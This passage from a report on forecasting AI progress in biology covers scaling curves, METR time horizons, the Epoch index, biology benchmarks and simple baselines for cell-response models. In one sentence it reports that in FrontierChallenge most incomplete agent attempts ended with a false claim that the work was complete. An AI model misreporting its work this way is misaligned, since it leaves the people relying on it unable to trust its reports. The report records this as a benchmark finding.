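| 2 | 17.4% | 17.2% |
| 3 | 29.6% | 25.4% |
| 4 | 45.7% | 32.0% |
| 5 | 62.7% | 36.1% |

By year 5, one curve has reached about 63% and is still climbing, while the other has almost levelled off at about 36%. The first three scores give no reason to prefer either curve. If the test has 200 questions, chance alone moves a score near 10% by about 2 points, which is several times the difference between the curves in year 1. Even in year 3, the 4-point gap is only slightly larger than the variation expected by chance.

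A ceiling of 40% could arise if the data the system receives are enough to settle only 40% of the questions, or if the answer key is often wrong. To choose between the curves, a forecaster has to find out why systems miss questions, not just fit the curves better. Krajewski and colleagues assume that accuracy would reach 100% with unlimited computing, although they offer a version of their law with a lower ceiling. When they tried a more flexible formula with a bend in it, its average error on the larger models was 2.5 points, against 2.0 for the simple law, so quite different curves do almost equally well over short distances.

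### METR's time horizons

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, avoids the 100% limit by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete. It records how long skilled people need for each task and fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its fitted chance of success is 50%. The original 170 tasks covered software, machine learning, computer security and some general reasoning.

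| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated in March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A March correction by METR cut values for recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 is from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). In May, METR said that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the last value in the record is a lower bound. This measure might not show whether later models stopped improving or improved much faster.

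METR's January table gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. Starting from March 2026, the faster rate reaches a working month around January 2027 and the slower one around January 2028. Both dates are for succeeding half the time at tasks like METR's, not for doing a month of laboratory work, since the tasks are mostly about software and involve no cells or animals.

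### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and researchers checked. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better.

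In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many benchmarks into one scale so that they could track a trend for longer than any single benchmark remains useful. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty is predicted to score 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were tested on both.

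The best models improved by 0.55 units a year on the original scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Extending the trend to October 2028 and converting it to METR's measure gave a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The upper end of that interval is more than ten times the lower, even though the calculation assumes the trend continues unchanged.

Epoch AI now publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled version with newer data. GPT-4 scores 125.8 on it, GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scores 167. Epoch estimates that frontier scores have risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Astra came about 13 months after GPT-5 and scored 17 points higher, so recent progress is at least as fast as that trend.

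The index needs a supply of hard tests. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of mathematics problems, was near the top of the difficulty scale. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that Astra had scored 97.6% on it and that Epoch had declared it saturated. Difficulty estimates for new tests are also uncertain. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest ones, because few models had yet scored well enough on them to show how fast scores would rise.

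A single number also doesn't show how a model's ability differs between fields. Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall ability predicted, and several did worse than predicted on a test involving images. A rise in the index is therefore weaker evidence of progress in biology than a rise in scores on biological tasks.

### The plateau hypothesis

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data fit a plateau as well as they fit exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max from November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, fell on 6 June 2025.

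The preprint's S-curve already looks wrong. A curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point and the curve fits the models closely, so the ceiling must be less than about twice GPT-5's time horizon, or roughly seven or eight hours on METR's newer scale. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the month the preprint appeared, and Mythos Preview has reached at least 16.

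Their second model is harder to dismiss. It treats ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning (the training that teaches models to work through problems at length). The base curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was projected to pass its own in June 2026. This model and METR's exponential give similar projections until about 3 July 2026, so the long horizons of early 2026 are not evidence for one over the other.

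METR's tasks cannot measure later models well enough to show whether time horizons have plateaued. The Epoch index offers an indirect check, because Ho and colleagues found that each equal increase in ability corresponds to multiplying the time horizon by the same factor. A plateau in horizons should therefore appear as a flat index, and Astra's score of 167 in September shows no flattening. But this is only one model, two months after the projections diverge, and the conversion between ability and time horizon is based on older models.

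Ge and colleagues say they want to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They also admit that their tests of fit are unfair. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a doubling from one minute to two minutes the same weight as a doubling from one hour to two hours. Ge and colleagues fitted their single S-curve by minimising errors in minutes, so the latest models determine almost all of the fit.

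Ge and colleagues' strongest point is that the trend may come from several technologies that multiply each other's effects. If each takes off as the last one flattens, the total can look exponential for years. Anyone who extends the trend is then predicting that new breakthroughs as large as reasoning will keep arriving on time. However, in the simplified model that Ge and colleagues analyse mathematically, the percentage growth rate can only fall. METR's doubling time has shortened since 2024, so that model does not match the record so far. The paper's fitted model can accelerate, because it switches reasoning on in September 2024.

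### Gaps in the public record

Predicting time horizons from training compute requires both numbers for the same systems. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, looked for them in public records up to 12 August 2026. Of 62 selected systems, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a METR horizon, but only 7 had both. All the systems with a horizon were closed, meaning their developers keep the model's parameters private, and 19 of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate, including all those released in 2026.

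Seven data points are enough to fit a line, but they can't show whether computing, better methods or different testing produced the trend. The line mostly describes how scores changed over time without explaining why, and the trend can change without warning if spending or research slows.

METR's programme also produced 52 (73.2%) of the 71 quantitative events in Costa's record, such as benchmark results and field experiments, so a flaw in its tasks or scoring would affect all 52. For seven systems that METR had measured with both the first and second versions of its tasks, Costa found that a doubling on the old scale corresponded to growth of about 2.3 times on the new one. If that relation held for every model, switching scales alone would shorten a doubling time of 100 days to 83.

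Costa's audit is a single-author preprint that covers a selection of systems, so its percentages describe only that sample. Costa used only public evidence, whereas developers know how much computing they used. The comparison of METR's two versions also has a wide interval, from almost no change in the growth rate to a 39% increase.

### Gains without a new model

Trends in scores are usually based on how testers happened to run each model, but better elicitation can raise a model's score after its release. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) expresses such gains as the increase in training compute that would have raised the score by the same amount. Most of the techniques it surveys were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase.

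McFadyen and colleagues raised token budgets and found that the gains varied greatly by task, so a forecaster cannot add the same allowance for better elicitation to every score.

Repeated attempts follow a rough law of their own. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes earlier findings that if pass@k is the share of questions a model gets right at least once in k attempts, then

−log(pass@k) ≈ u × k^(−v)

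where u and v depend on the model and the benchmark. Suppose that a model gets 10% right on the first attempt and that v is 0.3. Ten attempts bring it to about 32%, and a hundred to about 56%. If every question had the same 10% chance of success each time, ten attempts would already give 65%. Real progress is slower because many questions are so hard that the model almost never gets them right.

Krajewski and colleagues found that, on coding problems, extra attempts help more when a model was trained with more compute. Measurements on today's models may therefore understate the benefit for later ones. Some techniques do harm until models are large enough. Wei and colleagues describe a form of training on written instructions that improved a model with 68 billion parameters but worsened those with 8 billion or fewer. Other researchers soon got a similar technique to work on smaller models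 of a different design, so the size threshold was not fixed.

These findings weaken upper bounds that are based on trying every known technique on a current model. The findings matter less in a cancer laboratory, where checking each attempt takes an experiment.

### Why scaling might slow

The scaling law is itself a reason to expect cost to become a problem. With the exponent of −0.15 used above, each halving of the avoidable loss takes 100 times as much computing. If prices stayed the same, a developer who had spent $100 million on a run would need $10 billion for the next halving and $1 trillion for the one after that. Cheaper chips and better methods reduce these sums, but they have to keep improving to hold the cost down. Ge and colleagues think that prohibitive cost has already flattened progress in base models, and that reasoning hid the effect. Carlini's comparison with NASA's budget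 is a warning that spending can fall for reasons unrelated to what the technology can do.

Larger training runs also need more electricity. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that runs about 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030. They expected power and chip supply to be the tightest limits. On that estimate, power limits how fast computing can grow this decade but does not stop its growth.

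The argument from data also follows from the formula. If the number of training tokens D stops growing, the term B/D^b stops shrinking, and a larger model cannot bring the loss below E + B/D^b. Developers can partly make up for a shortage of human writing by training on text that models generate, or on problems whose answers a program can check. Both methods work best in mathematics and software. For the resistant breast tumour, the scarce data are measurements of living tissue, which neither method supplies.

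The case for continued progress is that these limits apply to particular inputs, and developers have several ways to improve a system. Reasoning and longer working time kept scores rising after 2024, when Ge and colleagues believe base models were levelling off. Sarma and colleagues also count computing trends among the more trustworthy parts of a forecast, because those trends follow from hardware economics and investors who stand to lose money. But better hardware would mostly extend the first link, in which more computing lowers loss. Whether a lower loss leads to a valid drug target depends on how much the existing data reveal about the tumour, which none of these trends measures.

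## Biology benchmarks: which gaps closed and which remain

Several research groups have built benchmarks from biologists' work, and these are a closer measure of the work in the breast cancer project than training loss or a general index. They directly test parts of the dry-lab stage, such as finding a fact in a paper, reading a figure or planning how to assemble a piece of DNA. Since 2024, models have repeatedly neared the maximum score on one set of tests, and researchers have then written a harder set on which the best models score far lower. The new low scores could reveal lasting weaknesses, or they could just reflect the practice of writing harder tests once models do well on the old ones.

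### The first tests

Medical exam questions no longer separate the best systems. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) cites an evaluation in which specialised clinical tools and general language models all scored between 88% and 96%.

LAB-Bench, released in 2024, was among the first benchmarks to cover practical research work. Its questions involved finding papers, reading figures and tables, looking things up in databases, handling DNA sequences and finding the fault in a laboratory protocol. Its developers used multiple-choice answers to make grading easy. They also pasted DNA sequences straight into the questions and showed each figure without the paper around it. Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) note in *LABBench2*, the paper on its successor, that models have since neared the maximum score on some parts of LAB-Bench and outperformed people on others.

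*The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) reports that many other biology tests were nearly saturated by December 2025. Cai works at SecureBio, which measures what AI systems can do in biology because those abilities could help someone cause harm. One of its benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in April 2025. The model gets all the necessary information at once and replies once, so the test leaves out the back-and-forth of troubleshooting at the bench. SecureBio also found that agents could match the median expert at writing scripts and protocols for single tasks, and it checked some of the protocols in a laboratory.

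### Finding and reading evidence

LABBench2 has more than 1,900 tasks, most of which require free-text answers. Laurent and colleagues ran it on models including GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with and without web search and code tools. Every model scored 26% to 46% lower than on the matching part of LAB-Bench. The phrase "differences in accuracy" suggests that these are percentage points, so a model that scored 80% on part of LAB-Bench could score as low as 34% on the new version, or 43% if the drop is relative. Because the models were the same on both tests, the drop measures how much harder the questions became.

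The most informative results come from questions about figures and tables, which Laurent and colleagues prepared in three versions. In one, the model receives the figure as an image. In another, it receives the whole paper and has to find the right figure. In the third, it receives only the question and has to find the paper as well. All the models read figures well when they had the image, and read tables even better. Scores fell when the models had to search the paper, and fell again when they also had to find it.

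Web search helped a lot with questions about the main text of papers, patents and clinical trials. It helped less with supplementary files, which hold much of a study's detail in spreadsheets, PDFs and other formats.

Database questions remained among the hardest parts of the test, and models still do badly on them even though they now have search tools. Models had little access to those tools when LAB-Bench came out, which seemed to explain their poor results on its database questions, but that explanation was incomplete. Laurent and colleagues suggest that models struggle to navigate each database's structure and to tell apart entries with similar names.

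### DNA sequences and cloning

Biologists often need to insert a gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that cells will copy. For example, to test whether a protein makes breast tumour cells resistant to a drug, a researcher might put its gene into a plasmid and the plasmid into the cells. Planning this work is called cloning design. Models scored higher than humans on LAB-Bench's multiple-choice cloning questions, although Laurent and colleagues warn that the human comparison on those questions has weaknesses.

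LABBench2 requires a complete cloning plan, which software checks. Code tools substantially raised scores on the cloning and sequence-handling tasks and reduced the differences between models. Models scored lowest when they had to fetch the sequence from a database themselves. They also did badly at finding or changing a short stretch within a long sequence, where one wrong letter makes the answer wrong.

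LABBench2 has only 14 cloning plans, so *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test with newer models. In 50 of its 65 tasks, the agent receives a request from a real laboratory notebook and up to eight starting plasmids. It writes a protocol from 42 permitted operations, which a simulator then carries out. The agent passes only if the result is a single product that exactly matches the target. In the other 15 tasks, the agent must also decide which pieces of DNA an experiment needs.

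GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 30.6% overall. The other seven systems, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, scored between 8.6% and 22.2%. On the protocol tasks alone, Astra passed 27.0% of the time, but it solved 36 of the 50 at least once in ten attempts. So Astra can do most of these tasks, but not reliably. A laboratory doing this kind of work knows what DNA it wants, so it could run several plans through a simulator before ordering materials. The other 14 tasks are better evidence of a real gap, because Astra failed them every time.

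Many failed plans were mostly right. A common error was choosing primers (short strands of DNA that mark where copying starts) that each fitted the target but would not work together in one reaction. One task was to design DNA for finding out what a cell's protein-making machinery does after it runs past a stop signal. Of 39 sets of DNA the systems submitted, 38 had the same four pieces built correctly, but none had the fifth, a control that rules out another explanation for the result. Several systems mentioned that explanation in their written answers but didn't design anything to test it.

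### From single analyses to whole studies

BixBench, an early test of biological data analysis, has 205 questions from 61 scenarios (*Bioinfoysis Technical Report*, 2026). Agents write and run code to answer each question. By June 2026, *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues) described BixBench as mostly saturated.

*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether agents could reproduce the analysis of an entire published study. For each of 20 studies, agents received the raw data, the research aim and instructions on which methods to use. Across the 20 studies, each agent had to produce 138 results, such as tables of which genes were more active in one group of samples than in another. A program compared each result with the published one, using a threshold that experts helped set. A pass means that the result supports the same main biological conclusion.

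The best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced 48% of the results, followed by Kimi K3 at 47%. Attempts took 6.8 hours and cost $43 on average. Some failures had little to do with biology. Claude Opus 5 scored 41%, partly because it saved some results in the wrong format. The lowest-scoring runs often stopped too early or kept repeating a step that didn't work. Koch and colleagues compare each step in these studies to the single tasks that challenged models in BixBench a year earlier, so agents are now getting through long sequences of steps that were once difficult for them individually.

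BixBench3's instructions included the methods, but in the original *GeneBench*, from April 2026, and its rebuilt version, *GeneBench-Pro*, the agent has to choose them. Both contain genetics problems that require several statistical decisions in a row. According to Koch and colleagues, each of the 129 problems in GeneBench-Pro requires 3 to 13 such decisions, on simulated data that may contain errors. The benchmark's developers estimate that an expert would take 10 to 40 hours per problem without help.

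On GeneBench-Pro, GPT-5.4 scored 8.9%, GPT-5.5 12.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 28.7%. The best model from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 16.0%. Models often detected a warning sign in the data but didn't account for it in their analysis. For example, a model might detect that two batches of samples had been processed differently and still choose a method that assumes identical processing.

In its September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports GeneBench-Pro scores of 37.1% for Astra and 32.3% for Sol. Sol had scored 28.7% in the original paper, so either the test or the way OpenAI ran it had changed. The fair comparison is between the two September scores, which differ by 4.8 points. OpenAI wrote this test and makes the models that lead on it. In *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, it promises to give a 50-question subset to Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, for independent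 testing.

### Professional judgement

LifeSciBench covers a wider range of work, including experimental design, troubleshooting and deciding what laboratory evidence means for patients. Its 750 tasks came from 173 scientists with doctorates and industry experience. Each task has a marking scheme with about 25 criteria, and an answer passes if it earns at least 70% of the points. Liu and colleagues, who mostly work at OpenAI, tested five models:

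| Model | Average score | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI specialised for the life sciences, did best at explaining findings and linking laboratory evidence to patients. It passed 45.1% of text-only tasks but 28.1% of those with files or links. It was better than GPT-5.5 at explaining mechanisms and designing experiments but no better at producing exact sequences and chemical structures.

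Every model failed every attempt at 171 of the tasks. The other 579, or 77%, were each solved at least once. As with cloning, the models' overall failure rate is far higher than the share of tasks that none of them has solved.

OpenAI's September page lists Astra at 60.3% on LifeSciBench, barely above Sol's 59.9%. On the same page, the FrontierMath Tier 4 score rises from 83.0% to 97.6%, so progress in mathematics is evidently a poor guide to progress on this kind of biology. Astra's LifeSciBench score is close to GPT-Rosalind's average score in June but far above its pass rate, so the size of any gain since June depends on which measure OpenAI used.

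### Questions without known answers

All these tests grade answers against what experts already know or have agreed on. Jeong's OpenBioRQ instead collects 12,553 biomedical questions that researchers consider open, including research priorities agreed on by patients and doctors. An agent can search ten biomedical databases before it replies. Because nobody knows the correct answers, a language model grades each reply against a checklist. For example, a reply about whether a type of treatment could slow Alzheimer's disease has to name the likely mechanism and state that no such treatment has entered a trial. A reply that earns at least half the points counts as solving the question.

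Three leading agents, which used Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, solved between 29% and 60% of the hardest questions. They rarely invented references, and only 0.7% of the 4,863 citations in Jeong's audit failed to lead to a real paper. But about 16% of the citations to real papers did not support the claim, or about 11% when a different model judged them.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested whether models can predict scientific results. Their test, CUSP, covers 4,760 events in eight disciplines from January 2024 to March 2026. Models have to predict whether a result will appear by a certain date, choose which of four methods will produce it, propose a method themselves, and predict when it will become public.

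On events after its training data ended, GPT-5.4 chose the right method 79.2% of the time, compared with 53.0% for GPT-4o, an older model, and 25% for guessing. But GPT-5.4 was right only 49.1% of the time about whether a result would appear, while always answering "no" would have scored 57.0%. It also predicted dates that were 9.5 months too late on average, and the other five models were late too.

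The coin-toss result is hard to interpret because GPT-5.4 scored about 50% even on events from before its training data ended, whose answers could have been in that data. The false statements are altered versions of real findings, so they may differ from the truth in a detail that few people would remember or predict. In one example, both statements concern drugs that act on the same opioid receptor, but they differ in whether the drug strengthens pain relief in mice. Low scores on such questions suggest that a model which can recognise a promising approach to the resistant breast tumour might still be unable to tell whether it will work, but they do not show that models are bad at predicting broader developments.

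### The record side by side

| Task | Earlier result | Later result | Human comparison | Are the two results comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature, figures and databases | Near the maximum on some parts of LAB-Bench | 26% to 46% lower on LABBench2 | Models beat people on some parts of LAB-Bench | No. Free-text answers and searching made the test harder |
| Cloning | Above people on LAB-Bench | 30.6% on BenchBench-Cloning (GPT-6 Astra) | Weak comparison on LAB-Bench | No. Complete plans replaced multiple choice |
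| Virology troubleshooting | GPT-4o matched the median expert | 43.8% (o3, April 2025) | Experts averaged 22.1% | Yes |
| Data analysis | BixBench mostly saturated | 48% on BixBench3 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Published results set the standard | No. Whole studies replaced single questions |
| Multi-stage genetics | 32.3% on GeneBench-Pro (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 37.1% (GPT-6 Astra) | 10 to 40 expert hours per problem | Yes |
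| Professional judgement | 59.9% on LifeSciBench (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 60.3% (GPT-6 Astra) | Scientists rated only the quality of the tasks | Yes |
| Hardest open questions | About 17% for open-weight models | 29% to 60% for three leading agents | No agreed answers | Partly. Failures by open-weight models defined the set |
| Whether a result will appear | 51.9% on CUSP (GPT-4o) | 49.1% (GPT-5.4) | Guessing gives 50% | Roughly. Each model faced events after its own training data |

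When the two results come from different tests, the lower number doesn't show that models got worse or how much they have improved.

### Whether researchers pick what models fail

A sceptic could say that new benchmarks look hard only because researchers fill them with questions that current models get wrong. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and researchers make a new test from the 200 it missed. If it always misses the same questions, it will score 0% on the new test, although its ability hasn't changed. If it missed them purely by chance, it will score about 80% again. A different model could score anywhere in between.

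Jeong defined the hardest questions in OpenBioRQ as those that three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) had all failed. Other models from the same families then solved about 17% of them, against 29% to 60% for the leading agents. The leading agents are stronger, but they also had an advantage because the questions weren't chosen based on their own failures. The open-weight models would still have done badly without this selection. In one group of 525 questions that Jeong sorted by difficulty, 49% were questions that all three models had failed, and only 6% counted as easy.

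GeneBench also shows how much a score can depend on the choice of problems. *GeneBench* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 25.0% on the original version. The same model scored 12.0% on the rebuilt version, so a forecaster who compared scores across the two would have underestimated progress. Scores on the original rose quickly, from 10.8% for GPT-5.2 Pro to 25.6% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 33.2% for GPT-5.5 Pro.

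Other benchmarks do not seem to have been limited to tasks that models failed. LifeSciBench includes 148 tasks that at least three of the five models passed half the time or more, and researchers who wanted only failures would have removed these. In BenchBench-Cloning, at least two systems passed six of the 15 design tasks on every attempt. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a set of 149 questions about changing laboratory protocols, kept tasks that experts rated highly for relevance and accuracy. *K-Bench* (2026) uses requests that scientists had sent to an AI agent.

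Quality checks can still make a test harder. *SciWorkBench* (2026) accepted only 98 of 647 proposed tasks, and one check was whether a shortcut would give the answer. Such a check improves the test, but it also removes tasks that a model could do easily, some of which may be common in real laboratories. A 30% pass rate on a carefully filtered benchmark therefore doesn't mean that models can do 30% of a biologist's work.

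LABBench2 has three versions of its figure questions, all based on the same figures. Scores fall when models have to find the paper themselves, and the selection of hard figures cannot explain that drop. This comparison is the clearest answer to the sceptic. The weakness was real in the models that Laurent and colleagues tested, though it may have shrunk in models released since.

### What the lagging tasks have in common

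Computer-based tasks on which the best systems still did badly include:

- finding a particular record in a specialised database
- getting information out of supplementary files, or from a figure in a paper that the system has to find first
- processing very large sets of raw data
- writing exact DNA sequences and chemical structures
- planning a complete cloning experiment with the right controls
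- changing the rest of an analysis after noticing a problem in the data
- predicting whether a particular experiment will work

Images are less likely to be the cause of failures than they used to be. On LABBench2, models read figures well when given them but struggled when they had to find them. On LifeSciBench, the pass rate was 17 points lower for tasks with attachments, but those attachments also include large data files and sequence files. The tasks with files may be harder in other ways as well, so the gap does not measure the effect of files alone.

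The evidence on whether models do worse on longer analyses is mixed. In BixBench3, models reproduced 30% of the results that came directly from raw data, 44% of those one step later and 24% of those further on. If errors simply accumulated, the middle group should not have done best. Data size had a clearer effect. Models averaged 37% on studies with less than 50 gigabytes of raw data, 34% on those with 50 to 100 and 10% on larger ones. There were only 20 studies, so some of this difference may be due to the topics of the largest ones.

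Quick feedback lets an agent correct itself. Code either runs or produces an error message, but an analysis that uses the wrong statistical method still runs and gives a believable number. The gap between noticing and acting in GeneBench fits this explanation. So do the missing controls in BenchBench-Cloning, since a set of DNA that lacks its control can still be built but won't answer the scientist's question.

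These causes will probably last for different lengths of time. Better database connections, sequence-handling tools and more storage are ordinary engineering, and Laurent and colleagues recommend the first two. A laboratory could add some of them without waiting for a new model. Judgement about which control to include or when to abandon a method probably needs better training, and the rise from 8.9% to 28.7% on GeneBench-Pro suggests that training can improve it. But part of the difficulty in predicting whether an experiment will work may be that existing data do not contain the answer.

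### What a high score leaves out

A high average score can hide how few tasks a system completes. *FrontierChallenge* (2026) has 97 scientific tasks, ten of them in the life sciences, and each requires a full set of files, such as code, tables and a report. The highest average score was 87.9 out of 100, but no system completed more than 20.6% of the tasks. In runs with one of the agent programs, 75.5% of the incomplete attempts ended with a claim that the work was complete, so someone would have had to check each of them.

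The strict pass rule counts a missing graph label as a failure, just as it does a wrong conclusion, so it makes the systems look worse than they would to a scientist who can fix a small omission in a few minutes. The pass rate is the better guide for someone deciding whether to hand over work without checking it, while the average is more useful for someone who will review the result anyway.

In benchmarks, people also make many of the decisions before the system starts. In BixBench3, a scientist has already chosen the question and the methods, partly because an agent that used a different but valid method would get different results and lose marks. In LifeSciBench, the system gets one reply and cannot ask what the scientist meant. Neither benchmark includes physical experiments or shows whether a laboratory with the system gets more done than one without it, which only trials with people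 can measure.

One LifeSciBench task comes close to choosing a target for the resistant breast tumour. Given measurements of gene activity across a slice of a patient's cervical cancer, a reply must name the one or two most promising targeted treatments. A reply could earn 61 of the marking scheme's 76 points, and pass, without naming either drug on the scheme or mentioning that immunotherapy might not work well for this patient. A reply with full marks would agree with the experts' conclusions from the slice, but no point depends on whether the patient's tumour shrank.

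## Biological prediction models compared with simple baselines

The writer in Transformer proposes a general rule that what nobody has measured cannot become training data. This limit would apply to every AI system, and it may help explain why language models did badly at predicting whether a particular experiment would work. The best evidence comes from specialised models that learn from biological measurements instead of text. Researchers have compared many of these models with deliberately simple methods, called baselines.

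### Two explanations for one correlation

Put precisely, the argument is that if two mechanisms fit all existing data equally well, no analysis of those data can show which one is right. Suppose researchers measure a protein, A, in 100 breast tumours treated with the same drug:

| | Resistant to the drug | Responding to the drug |
|---|---|---|
| High level of A | 40 | 10 |
| Low level of A | 10 | 40 |

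At least two causal diagrams fit this table:

- **A → resistance.** Half of the tumours have a high level of A. It makes them more likely to resist the drug, so 80% of them do, against 20% of the rest.
- **Resistance → A.** Something else makes half of the tumours resistant. Resistant cells then tend to produce more A, so 80% of those tumours have a high level of it, against 20% of the rest.

Both diagrams predict the same four numbers, so no analysis of the table, however intelligent, could show which is correct. A larger sample would only repeat the same proportions. Whether A is a good drug target depends on which diagram is correct. If A causes resistance, lowering it in every tumour would cut the share of resistant tumours from 50% to 20%, but if A is only a by-product, the share would stay at 50%. An experiment that lowers A in resistant cells would distinguish the two.

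Anyone who argues from "all existing data" has to show that no existing result would help answer the question, which is hard when nobody has read everything. For example, another laboratory may have found that A pumps the drug out of cells, and a system that had read every paper could make the connection. The argument also rules out only certainty, which a laboratory doesn't need if it tests its targets anyway.

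### Why AlphaFold worked

AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins that nobody has measured, so the rule is false if it means that every case needs its own measurement. The model did need many measured proteins that follow the same regularities as the unmeasured ones.

In *AI for Biologists*, Cai, Kleist and colleagues (2026) review what biological AI models have learned and where they fail. They report that the Protein Data Bank, the archive AlphaFold learned from, grew from 7 structures in 1971 to more than 250,000. AlphaFold also used the sequences of related proteins, which contain evidence of which amino acids touch in the folded protein, because those tend to mutate together. Its output was well defined, since it had to give a position in space for every atom. AlphaFold came close to experimental accuracy in CASP, an independent contest in which entrants predict structures before they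 can see the measured ones.

Few other problems have all three features:

| Problem | Standardised data | Defined output | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a protein | More than 250,000 structures | Position of every atom | Blind contest |
| Effect of a mutation on a protein | More than 200 large experiments in one shared benchmark | A score for each mutation | Laboratory measurements |
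| Effect of DNA on gene activity | Many standard laboratory tests | Signal at each position | Mostly tests that the developers chose |
| Response of a cell to a change in one gene | Large screens in a few cell lines | Activity of every gene | Experiments left out of training, with disputed scoring |
| Why a patient's tumour became resistant | Biopsies that each show one moment | No single form | Treating patients and waiting |

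Weather forecasters can calculate what they haven't observed because they have equations for the atmosphere but, as Transformer points out, biologists have no such equations for the body.

AlphaFold2 is good at predicting protein structures, but according to Cai and colleagues, it largely fails to predict how a single destabilising mutation disrupts a protein's shape.

### Predicting how cells respond

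Perturbation prediction means predicting how a cell's gene activity changes when someone alters a gene or adds a drug. It matters for the breast cancer project because researchers could use a model that did it well to search for targets without running an experiment for each one. Several developers have trained foundation models for this purpose on measurements of gene activity in millions of single cells. A foundation model learns general patterns from a large body of data and can then be adapted to many tasks.

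In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025), Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other deep-learning models, GEARS and CPA. Three of the foundation models were not designed to predict perturbation effects, so the researchers added a simple component that turned their output into predictions.

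One test used leukaemia cells in which experimenters had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted gene activity for the other half. The baseline added the two single effects. For example, if activating gene A raises the activity of gene C by 1 unit on a logarithmic scale, and activating gene B raises it by 0.5, the baseline predicts a rise of 1.5 when both are activated. All seven models had substantially larger errors than the baseline.

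Adding two genes' separate effects can never predict an interaction, meaning a joint effect that differs from the sum. But only about 4% of the 124,000 measured combinations showed an interaction, so a method that ignores interactions is right most of the time. The deep models should have done better than adding on this 4%, but they found interactions no better than a baseline that always predicts no change. When they predicted that two genes would strengthen each other's effects, they were rarely right.

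Another test used three datasets from two cell lines to measure how well the models predicted the effects of altering genes that had not been altered in their training data. One baseline predicted the average of all the responses in the training data, whatever the gene. Another was a linear model, which multiplies a short list of numbers for each gene by fitted weights. No deep-learning model consistently beat either of them.

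The same linear model consistently beat all the other methods when it was first trained on perturbation experiments in a different cell line. Training on millions of undisturbed cells had helped only slightly. This fits the example of protein A, because undisturbed cells show which genes vary together, while experiments that alter a gene show what it affects. The missing data were from such experiments, and some already existed.

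Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from what they describe as cancer cell lines. They asked the models' developers to check the study's code, so careless use of the models is a less likely explanation for the results.

### How the choice of metric changes the result

Suppose altering a gene raises the activity of 10 genes by 1 unit each and leaves 990 others alone. A baseline that predicts no change has a total squared error of 10. A model that predicts all 10 changes perfectly but is wrong by 0.15 units on each of the other genes has a total squared error of about 22. The baseline scores better, although it identifies none of the affected genes. If the test instead ranks genes by predicted change, or gives more weight to genes that respond, the model scores much better.

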